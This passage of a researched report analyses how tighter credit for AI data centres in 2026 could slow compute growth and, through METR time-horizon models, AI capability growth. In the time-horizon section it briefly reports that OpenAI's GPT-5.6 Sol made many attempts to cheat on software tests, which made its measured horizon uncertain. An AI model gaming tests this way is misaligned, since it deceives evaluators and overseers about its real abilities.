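For the median data-centre project, the wider spread would have a larger effect on new construction. In the earlier example of a $9 billion site with $1 billion a year available for debt payments, raising the interest rate from 6% to 7.18% cuts the loan from $7.5 billion to $6.9 billion. The owners must then put in about $2.1 billion of equity instead of $1.5 billion. A developer with $6 billion of equity could start fewer than three such sites instead of nearly four, unless tenants agreed to pay more rent.

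Sites that already had financing were better protected. Bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus fell to just under 92 cents on the dollar, and bonds for Project Excalibur, a Microsoft-backed site, fell below 88 cents. These lower prices didn't require the borrowers to repay early. But new bonds for similar sites had to compete with the old ones, which now offered buyers a higher yield. Investors had already demanded more for Meta's El Paso project in July.

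### Which deals did companies shelve?

iAfrica reported in November that borrowers had shelved some planned bond offerings, but didn't name them. Several cases are public. Two of them, Prime and Pure, date from the summer and so came before the main selloff.

| Company | Original plan | What it did | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Data Centers | $600m bond, later $500m | shelved the sale | may try again |
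| Pure Data Centres | €1bn bond | abandoned the sale | chose bank finance |
| Firmus | $5bn share listing | pulled or paused it in October | no new date reported |
| AirTrunk | listing of a property trust | pulled or paused it in October | no new date reported |
| SB Energy | share listing | pulled or paused it in October | still working on the Ohio site in late November |
| QTS | $800m of private notes | raised about $300m in notes and bank debt | its older bank loan stays in place |
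| CoreWeave | unsecured borrowing | ruled it out at current yields through 2027 | turning to a loan secured on chips |

Prime and Pure had tried the Nordic high-yield market, where companies without a credit rating can raise money quickly. PolarDC, another developer, had sold a record €800 million of bonds there in May. But the market is small and mostly serves medium-sized businesses, and its buyers had trouble judging data centres, according to Bloomberg's *AI Borrowers Are Pushing a Niche Credit Market to Its Limits*. Some buyers were disappointed that so little of Pure's revenue came from AI. Pure's bond sale failed, but the company said banks had offered it better terms, so it could still raise money.

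QTS's difficulty was more surprising because it is one of the largest data-centre developers, belongs to Blackstone and has an investment-grade rating. It began selling $800 million of notes on 26 October and expected to set a price within days. By mid-November, it had sold $100 million of seven-year notes at 2.45 percentage points over the benchmark and was arranging a $200 million bank loan. Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, attributes this to some investors wanting a higher yield than Blackstone would pay and others having already bought so much QTS debt that they couldn't take any more.

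Blackstone's refusal makes sense only in light of later borrowing. An extra percentage point on $800 million would have cost $8 million a year, a small sum for QTS. But QTS had raised about $11 billion in 18 months, and investors would have used the new yield as a reference for its later bonds and for those of other Blackstone companies. An extra point on $11 billion would cost $110 million a year.

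QTS planned to use the $800 million to repay bank debt, so the smaller sale didn't take money away from a building site. But the banks still hold a loan they had expected to pass on to insurers and other investors, which leaves them less room for new construction loans. Freedom Bunker concludes that weaker developers will have a much harder time. That is plausible, but the article is strongly pessimistic in tone and names no QTS site where work has stopped.

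Public sources also don't report any large site stopping because of the three paused listings. Firmus had about $30 billion of debt and couldn't convince investors of its revenue forecasts. It now has to find $5 billion of equity elsewhere or build more slowly. Deals for finished sites continued. In November, Blue Owl bought a 54 MW data centre in Virginia for $780 million, borrowing two thirds of it from Citibank and Wells Fargo (Cornfield, 2026, *Blue Owl Acquires Northern Virginia Data Center for $780M*). The purchase added no computing capacity, but the seller can use the money to build more.

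The shelved bonds are tiny relative to the market. QTS's shortfall and Prime's abandoned sale come to about $1 billion, or 0.2% of the more than $500 billion of AI-related debt that Head Topics reports for the year. This comparison leaves out developers who asked their banks about a bond, were discouraged and never announced a sale.

### How CoreWeave kept borrowing

CoreWeave's debt had the largest repricing. The yield on its unsecured bonds rose from about 15% in October to around 17.5% by the time of the Reuters analysis. At 17.5%, borrowing $1 billion would cost $175 million a year in interest, and few chips could earn enough to justify that.

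CoreWeave responded by offering lenders better security. It plans a loan facility backed by NVIDIA chips, at an expected cost of 7% to 7.5%, that would cover more than 90% of the related capital spending. For a $10 billion chip purchase, it would need less than $1 billion of its own money. Its 2025 loan for the OpenAI contract cost about 8.3%, so secured borrowing may have become slightly cheaper while unsecured borrowing became almost unaffordable. Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in October that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling, and these rates support that claim only for its secured debt.

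The more chips CoreWeave pledges to new lenders, the less its unsecured bondholders would recover if it failed, so they will want an even higher yield. CoreWeave can keep borrowing this way as long as its customer contracts satisfy the secured lenders. It will have more trouble paying for things that no single contract covers, such as overruns or the remaining tenth of each chip purchase.

### Why a failed refinancing stops the next site

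Many borrowers will have to replace old debt between 2027 and 2029. More than 60% of the world's high-yield bonds due in those years date from 2019 to 2021, when interest rates were low, and new ones cost about one percentage point more, according to ANI's *Higher borrowing costs, energy prices to weaken global credit conditions in 2027* (2026). This higher cost is why Moody's has warned about weaker borrowers. About 17% of the 607 borrowers Moody's tracks already add interest to their debt instead of paying it in cash, an arrangement called payment-in-kind interest, according to Reuters' *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*.

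Few of these bonds can have paid for today's AI data centres, because companies sold them before the boom began. The refinancing wave still matters for AI construction because all these borrowers will ask the same lenders for money just as banks want repayment of the construction loans they made in 2025 and 2026.

When a developer can't refinance the loan on a finished, occupied site, closing the site is usually the worst choice for everyone. The $9 billion site in the example brings in $1 billion a year after running costs. Lenders who shut it down would lose that income and be left with an empty building. They are more likely to extend the loan at a higher rate and take the cash that would otherwise go to the owners. If they seize the site, they can sell it with the tenant still in place.

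Renewing loans at higher interest rates leaves a developer with less money for new sites. Suppose a developer owns four of these sites, each with a $7.5 billion loan due, and has $6 billion to spend on new ones. If interest rates are still 6%, it can renew all four loans and start almost four new sites. If rates have risen to 8%, each existing site supports $0.9 billion less debt, so the developer must put $3.6 billion into the four existing sites. The remaining $2.4 billion is just enough equity for one new site at the higher rate. All four existing sites stay open, but the developer adds about three quarters fewer new ones.

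A finished building without power is in a weaker position because it earns no income. According to Moody's *Power without delivery*, the gap between completing a site and being able to use it could be a growing source of financing risk. A long lease with a financially strong tenant limits the danger to lenders, who may still be repaid even if the site opens late. Old chips are another exception, because an owner would switch them off if rents fell below the cost of electricity and staff, whatever happened to the loan.

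Moody's doesn't expect a broad rise in defaults among risky borrowers, according to ABC Color's *Moody’s anticipa presiones crediticias y una prueba de rentabilidad para la IA* (2026). It says credit markets are open and working properly, and sees the danger mainly in the most indebted developers, lenders and financing companies. But it also says that if one large sponsor cut its spending, the effects could quickly reach several industries.

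### How far does the telecom comparison go?

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans because they expected internet traffic to keep multiplying. Established carriers paid for some of this from their profits. Many newer carriers had little revenue and relied on shares, high-yield bonds and bank loans. Equipment makers such as Lucent also lent customers money to buy their products, much as chip makers now support neoclouds.

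Traffic grew more slowly than forecast, prices fell, and investors stopped providing money. American carriers' capital spending roughly halved between 2000 and 2003. Global Crossing, which had built one of the largest international networks, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. It kept operating while a court reorganised its debts, and a Singaporean company bought a majority stake for $250 million, a tiny fraction of the network's construction cost. Much of the industry's fibre went unused for years, until traffic grew and later owners put it into service.

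Data centres from that period also stood empty, with vacancy reaching 50% to 70% in places such as Northern Virginia, Dallas and Silicon Valley, according to Manzi, Georges and colleagues in *Data Center Risk if AI Promises Fade*. They note that developers now sign tenants for most projects before building. That reduces the risk of empty buildings, as long as the tenants can pay.

The Federal Reserve has compared the hyperscalers' cumulative capital spending and debt issuance since 2020 with those of the telecom cycle that began in 1995. Neither has yet exceeded the telecom figure, but Michael Barr said in November 2026 that "they may do so soon", according to Asianet Newsable. The comparison is approximate because the hyperscalers' capital spending includes items unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

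The borrowers are much stronger this time. Telecom start-ups with no profits had to stop building once investors left. Amazon could have paid for four fifths of its construction in the year to September 2026 from its own cash flow. Smaller developers and neoclouds look more like the telecom start-ups, and bond investors treated them roughly that way in the autumn.

An AI slump would leave less for the next generation of companies to use than the telecom slump did, because computing equipment loses its value faster than fibre. Fibre lasts for decades, so a company could buy it cheaply in 2002 and still use it in 2020. If a glut left Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion campus idle for five years, the owner would probably still have a useful building and power connection, which cost $13 billion with the land, but the $28 billion of computing equipment would be nearly worthless.

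In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, Wang and Chen (2026) call analogies with earlier booms "useful but dangerous" because AI has a different supply chain and makes money differently. They prefer to judge each part of the industry separately, and see most of the danger in areas such as speculative data-centre projects.

### Did tighter credit cause any of this?

Bad news about demand for AI makes lenders more cautious and gives companies a good reason to build less, so a fall in construction after such news doesn't show that a lack of credit caused it. In the telecom slump, carriers lost access to money at about the time they learned they had too much fibre, so many would have cut their spending even if lenders had been generous.

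The autumn of 2026 is just as hard to interpret, because OpenAI's weak revenue raised doubts about AI demand while the rise in government yields affected every borrower. Credit spreads partly separate the two effects. 樊 reports that the Federal Reserve found little change in spreads on investment-grade corporate bonds in general, so lenders were worried about AI in particular. Yet the same doubts about AI demand added 0.15 percentage points to the spreads of the four strongest hyperscalers and 1.18 points to those of data-centre projects. The projects' weak finances and the risk of late completion probably account for much of the difference. Some of it may still reflect demand, because losing a customer hurts a project with one tenant more than it hurts Amazon.

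The Michigan and QTS cases are better tests of how tighter financing affects construction, because the lenders' reasons had less to do with demand for computing. Blue Owl was worried about Oracle's debt, and some of QTS's investors already held as many of its bonds as they wanted. In Michigan, another investor replaced Blue Owl within about four months, and QTS kept its old bank loan. Both cases suggest that a sound project can lose a lender without much delay. But both companies were unusually well connected, so a small developer might have waited longer or given up.

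At other sites, the delays came first and frightened the lenders. Edged Compute's data centre in Chicago won't open until 2028 because its power transmission is late, and S&P responded by downgrading its bonds from BB+ to BB. Project Jupiter's loans lost value after its permit problems. The falling bond prices and late buildings at these two sites could be mistaken for evidence that lenders had slowed construction.

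On this evidence, tighter credit has so far changed who pays for data centres, and on what terms, much more than how many get built. It is too early to rule out a larger effect on construction. Developers of sites due to open in early 2027 raised most of their money before the selloff, and large campuses take two years or more to build, so a drop in new loans in late 2026 might not reduce the capacity coming into use until late 2028. The number of construction starts in 2027 will give an earlier indication. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing developers with similar tenants and power supplies whose loans happen to fall due at different times. If those who had to refinance during the selloff started fewer new sites than the rest, weak demand could not easily explain the difference.

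## How much would capability growth slow if compute growth slowed?

If fewer data centres get loans in late 2026, AI developers could have less new computing capacity from late 2028. How much this would slow improvement in their models depends on how closely capabilities follow compute. Most attempts to estimate that relationship use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, then tests which tasks a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects a model to complete half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter for the same model because it requires success four times in five.

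AI models' 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected that limits on compute would slow this growth "somewhat", and that more work on algorithms would make up part of the loss. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate a much larger effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

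### From compute growth to longer time horizons

The model starts with what determines a time horizon:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A measures the quality of the algorithms. Doubling A lets a developer reach the same horizon with half the training compute, so A × C is effective compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon.

Better algorithms come from research, which needs compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

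dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much more experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic quality:

growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experiments raise this growth rate, and past discoveries lower it because they have used up the easier ideas. If experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects eventually balance:

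growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Compute has grown so fast that most of this adjustment takes only months, so the model treats the balance as already reached.

The last step relies on history. Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this is possible only if a 1% increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, γ. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's research and development (R&D) compute, then:

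growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which together give a multiplier of about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold and doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR measured. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, to twofold a year, the horizon grows 1.8-fold and takes 13.6 months to double.

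### A test on two families of models

If the model is right, log horizon should be a linear function of log compute for any fixed set of algorithms, with the same slope for every set. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Each family contains small and large versions that its developer trained in nearly the same way, so the versions differ mainly in compute.

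The Llama models' time horizons were measured on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does it. The other models' horizons were estimated from their scores on standard benchmarks. The resulting 30 data points cover about four orders of magnitude of training compute. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after each model family and benchmark was allowed its own starting level.

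The line levelled off somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained its small, medium and large Llama models on the same amount of text, although a larger model needs more text to make the best use of its compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced equally good predictions. This raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

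On these figures, a developer that uses ten times as much training compute without changing its algorithms gets a horizon about 2.8 times as long. To double the horizon, it would need about 4.6 times as much compute.

Whitfill and colleagues also used the slope to estimate algorithmic progress. They calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed horizons, then removed the growth in training compute. The result, about 3.5-fold a year, is in line with earlier research, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

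The test supports only part of the model. It shows that horizons lengthen fairly regularly with more training compute, but algorithms were fixed in both families, so it can't show how experiments improve algorithms. More than half of the 0.89 multiplier comes from γ, and the rest depends on the assumed link between experimental compute and new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and the trend between compute and horizon may bend.

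### OpenAI's spending plan and month-long tasks

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They then projected it to 2030 using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assuming that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

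In one forecast, if compute growth slows, AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the compute trend continues. The delay is about two years for one-week tasks and seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability.

The delays differ because a slowdown affects only the progress that remains when it begins. If the horizon's growth rate halved at the start of 2029, a milestone due at the end of 2028 would be unaffected, one due a year into the slowdown would come a year late, and one due five years into it would come five years late. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so on any trend it reaches a length of one month at a later date, and more of its growth falls in the slow period.

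The robustness appendix uses a curve instead of a straight line, so that each further increase in compute helps less. The curve fits the test data slightly better, explaining 97.2% of the variation, and it delays one-week tasks at 50% reliability by seven years instead of two. If returns to compute do diminish, the main forecast understates the delays.

OpenAI has since planned to spend much more. If its compute spending grows steadily from $50 billion in 2026, the February target of about $600 billion in total by 2030 implies growth of about 45% a year, and July's $856 billion plan implies about 64%. The revision should shorten the forecast delay but not remove it, because even 64% a year is much slower than the tripling planned for 2026.

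### From 16 hours to a working month

Models have improved faster than this forecast's trend. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 214 minutes on METR's current tasks. If that had doubled every seven months, the best model of spring 2026 would have reached about eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The forecast's dates are therefore outdated, but its method can still show how a slowdown would affect progress from here.

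A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 16 hours to a month takes 3.4 doublings:

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

This takes about 13.5 months at four months per doubling, which is close to METR's trend since 2023. If the rate of compute growth halves at the start and horizon growth slows by the same proportion, each doubling takes eight months and the total is 27 months.

A financing squeeze would not slow capability growth immediately, because developers already have sites under construction. If horizon growth continues at its old pace for six months and then halves, the horizon reaches a working month in about 21 months. If the fast pace continues, the horizon passes a month around the middle of 2027, more than a year before a fall in lending in late 2026 would much affect new capacity. In that case, a squeeze could delay only later milestones.

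The starting point is also uncertain. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At four months per doubling, reaching tasks that take people a working month would take 20 months from the low end of that interval and five months from the high end. That 15-month difference is larger than the delay from halving growth in the example. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's many attempts to cheat.

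METR noted in its original paper that long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. This holds over eight doublings, but over three or four, the starting point matters about as much as the doubling time.

### Did compute growth speed up with the time horizon?

METR (2026) published new estimates in January, based on a larger set of tasks. The table shows how long the 50% horizon took to double. The last column shows how fast R&D compute would have had to grow to produce each trend, given the 0.89 multiplier.

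| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon growth per year, new tasks | Compute growth required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 25-fold |

The first row of new estimates still uses old results for models released before 2023. METR also warns that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which made older models look worse and recent ones better. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. Even so, both sets of tasks show faster growth after 2023. Later fits that include models up to April 2026 give a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, according to Poleg.

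Compute doesn't seem to have grown nearly fast enough to explain this. OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled during 2025. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so its compute grew somewhat faster than its power, but nowhere near 25-fold. The training compute of individual models didn't rise steadily either. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year. This comparison leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it doesn't refute the model by itself, but it shows that a better AI model doesn't always need a larger training run.

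A change in how developers train and use their models better explains the acceleration in capabilities. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability. For three of them, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

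Reasoning models appeared at about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, and to spend more compute on each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes. The changes could raise capabilities quickly without faster growth in total compute if developers moved existing compute to a more productive use, but a company can't keep increasing that use's share of its compute for ever.

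Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that the jump to Mythos might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain, so the recent acceleration doesn't prove that capabilities have become independent of compute. But it undermines one of the model's two historical premises, that the horizon has grown at a constant rate. A simple proportional rule fits 2019 to 2025 as a whole much better than it fits the last two years, so its forecast of an exact halving is too precise.

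### What if AI does more of the research?

The main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model treats compute as the only input to research, so neither human researchers nor AI systems that do research affect how fast algorithms improve. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an accelerating pace without more hardware.

An appendix adds human researchers. Research then depends on both experimental compute and labour:

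growth of Y = γ × [growth of C + (λ/β) × ((1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L)]

L is the amount of research labour, and α is its weight relative to experimental compute. Using rough estimates for OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues set α at 0.67 and assume that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour makes little difference because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. If a lack of money slows a company's hiring as well as its compute purchases, horizon growth again falls by the full 50%.

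AI labour could grow much faster than human labour. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) provided the first detailed outside evidence on how much AI labour contributes. Over 11 weeks, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

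Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an older model a few months earlier. If productivity doubles every four months, staff grow 1.6-fold a year and compute grows fourfold a year, total research labour grows almost 13-fold a year. Under the appendix formula, the horizon would then grow about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI's help, which is within METR's range for the speedup.

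Under those conditions, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about a quarter. But AI researchers also run on chips, so a developer with fewer new chips than it planned can run fewer copies of them, and the models it trains to do research will improve more slowly. In the extreme case where slower compute growth also halves the growth of AI labour, horizon growth would fall by half. A reasonable range for these assumptions is therefore a reduction of between a quarter and a half, depending mainly on how much AI labour needs compute.

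METR's evidence can't narrow this range much. Anthropic's training compute kept growing during the period, though no faster than before, so nobody observed what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but that judgement is about Anthropic's expected supply. A company that had just lost access to credit might be in a very different position.

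The size of the speedup is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) takes METR's report as a sign that AI may soon improve itself without much human help, and points to the lack of visible bottlenecks. However, METR was told that AI mostly helps human researchers rather than working alone, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to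 KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

There is also evidence that progress on benchmarks overstates progress in real work. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can grade. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research is much messier. He cites OpenAI's data on its own work, in which the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, AI labour may also contribute less to research than employees estimate. Compute would then remain the more important input, and slower compute growth would cut capability growth by closer to a half than a quarter.

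### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Many real algorithmic improvements help more at some scales than at others. In the formula Y = F(A × C), however, a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at any scale, so a method that doubles it for a small university project also doubles it for a frontier training run.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) breaks down the gains in language-model training by innovation, measuring each gain by how much more compute the older method would need to match the newer one. For the largest compute budgets, the combined gain was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from innovations that help more as compute grows.

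Most of this scale-dependent gain came from two changes. Developers replaced LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers, which can process many words at once. Later, they learned from a study of a model called Chinchilla that they should train smaller models on more text for a given amount of compute. A developer with a very small budget would have gained much less from either change.

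Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better algorithms may come from larger compute budgets. Suppose a method helps a small training run as much as doubling its compute would, and helps a run a thousand times larger as much as a tenfold increase would. Moving from the small run to the large one raises the method's measured value fivefold, although nobody has discovered anything new. If compute budgets stopped growing, this source of progress would stop too, however many researchers a company employed.

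This makes it harder for AI labour to replace compute. An AI researcher could invent an excellent method but lack the chips to get most of its benefit. However, the evidence depends on extrapolating experimental results to larger scales and covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning may behave differently.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves the question open. Its main analysis assumes that better algorithms improve capability by the same amount at any scale, but an appendix considers whether they help more in larger training runs. Testing this would require comparing old and new models trained with equal compute at several very different scales, and few developers train frontier models across such a range.

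### A developer with a tenth of the compute

Whitfill and colleagues consider slower growth in compute. A separate analysis from July 2026 examined the effect of a developer suddenly losing 90% of its R&D compute. It used a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a simulation from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The simulation includes AI systems doing research.

In this analysis, the developer cuts training, experiments and AI researchers by the same proportion. It keeps its best existing model and continues to improve it. The growth rate of the model's effective compute is:

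g = T × S / K

If a developer's yearly training computation falls to a tenth, its rate of progress at first falls to a tenth too. Progress then recovers somewhat, because software efficiency keeps rising while the total effective compute already put into the model grows slowly. The recovery continues until the two grow at the same rate.

Software also improves more slowly than before, since the developer can run fewer experiments and AI researchers. The lasting slowdown is:

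slowdown = (m × 10ᵇ)^(1 / (1 + b))

Here m is the factor by which research effort falls, and b measures how quickly software improvements get harder to find. The slowdown equals m if improvements don't get harder to find, and approaches the full factor of ten if they get harder very quickly. With m at 4 and b at 1, progress slows by a factor of 6.3.

The simulations give a median slowdown of about six, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before AI can automate coding, the median is about five. One important input, how much research effort depends on experimental compute, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The estimate may also be too low, because the simulation assumes that developers never have to train a new model from scratch, which some advances require.

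| | Whitfill and colleagues | Tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | compute grows more slowly | the developer has a tenth of the compute, and the amount stays fixed |
| Comparison case | compute keeps growing at its past rate | the developer keeps all its compute, but the amount stays fixed |
| AI doing research | excluded | included, but slowed by the cut |
| Main result | halving compute growth halves horizon growth | the same progress takes about six times as long |

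The two results concern different events, so they don't contradict each other, but the models disagree about what happens when compute stops growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms keep improving for a while, but ideas get harder to find and horizon growth gradually falls towards zero. In the AI Futures Model, AI researchers can keep improving the software on a fixed stock of chips, but a developer with a tenth of the compute still needs about six years to do what would otherwise take one.

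A financing squeeze would probably leave a developer with somewhat less compute than it had planned, rather than take away 90% of what it already has. The effect then depends on whether compute growth recovers. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a one-off shortfall eventually delays the time horizon by exactly as long as it delays compute, which was about seven weeks in the earlier example of a 10% shortfall. If growth then returns to its old rate, the delay gets no longer. If lenders and shareholders fund only slower growth year after year, the delay keeps increasing, reaching two and a half years after five years at half the old growth rate.

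## How should a capability trend be read when funding drives part of it?

Forecasters usually plot AI capabilities against time and extend the line. Part of the past progress came from compute budgets that grew three- or fourfold a year. A forecaster therefore needs to know which sources of progress can continue.

### What multiplies into training compute

A developer can raise the training compute of its models in four ways, and the growth rates multiply:

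growth of training compute = growth of spending × growth of computation per dollar × growth of share × growth of run length

Spending is what the developer pays for compute in a year. The share is the fraction of the developer's compute stock that the training run uses while it lasts.

| Factor | Yearly growth | Basis | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 3-fold (OpenAI), 4-fold (Anthropic) | estimates to 2026 | what investors and customers will pay |
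| Computation per dollar | 1.35-fold | chip prices and performance | none fixed, but it needs better chips |
| Share of the stock | about 0.7-fold | calculated for OpenAI from the other rows | 100% |
| Run length | 1.4-fold | frontier language models since 2020 | about nine months |
| Training compute | 4.2-fold | large models since 2018 | set by the rows above |

The spending rates come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Dividing the growth of training compute by the other three factors gives the figure for the share. This figure is rough because the rows cover different periods and companies, and Epoch AI has few estimates for closed models released after early 2025. A falling share is plausible, though, since developers now use far more compute to run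 experiments and serve customers than in 2018.

An older breakdown by Epoch AI covers growth in training compute by hardware instead of budget. Since 2018, the number of chips in a large training run has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and the length of the run by 1.53. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. They needed no larger data centres, so this part of the growth depended much less on investors than the rising number of chips did.

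### Which factors run out

A developer that starts a run early gets more training time but commits itself to the algorithms and chips of the starting date. Suppose these together improve at a continuous rate g, and the model has to be ready by a fixed date. The value of a run of length d is then proportional to:

d × e^(−g × d)

The best length for a training run, in years, is d = 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and chip price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of chips 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall to less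 than six months.

Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2-fold to threefold a year, unless developers put more chips on each run. If capabilities improved more slowly in 2028 for this reason, a forecaster could easily and wrongly blame investors.

Computation per dollar has no comparable ceiling, but its growth can stall for a while. NVIDIA, for example, plans to pass some of its higher memory costs on to customers. The gain also depends on the kind of work. Over one year, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so newer chips may help a developer more with serving customers than with training models.

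Spending is also limited because OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a growing share of the world's compute, and that share can't pass 100%. They had perhaps 20% at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, and they reach about 80% within five years. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown more slowly than the world's compute does in that illustration, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows at that rate, they would reach 80% in three years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the whole industry, and continuing to quadruple their compute each year would require the world's AI capex to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion.

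### Training, experiments and customers

The training run that produces a released model uses a small part of a developer's research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Part spent on final runs |
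|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216m | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, not of arithmetic operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one video model whose cost Denain and Wu could estimate only to within a factor of ten.

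Anthropic's prospectus gives the best recent figures on how a developer divides compute between customers and research. The last two rows are estimates by Tom's Hardware.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn (44%) | $2.38bn (27%) |
| Free access, at most | $0.12bn (5%) | $0.64bn (7%) |
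| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn (51%) | $5.93bn (66%) |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over the same year, so it could serve far more business with a smaller share of its compute. OpenAI, by contrast, used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users.

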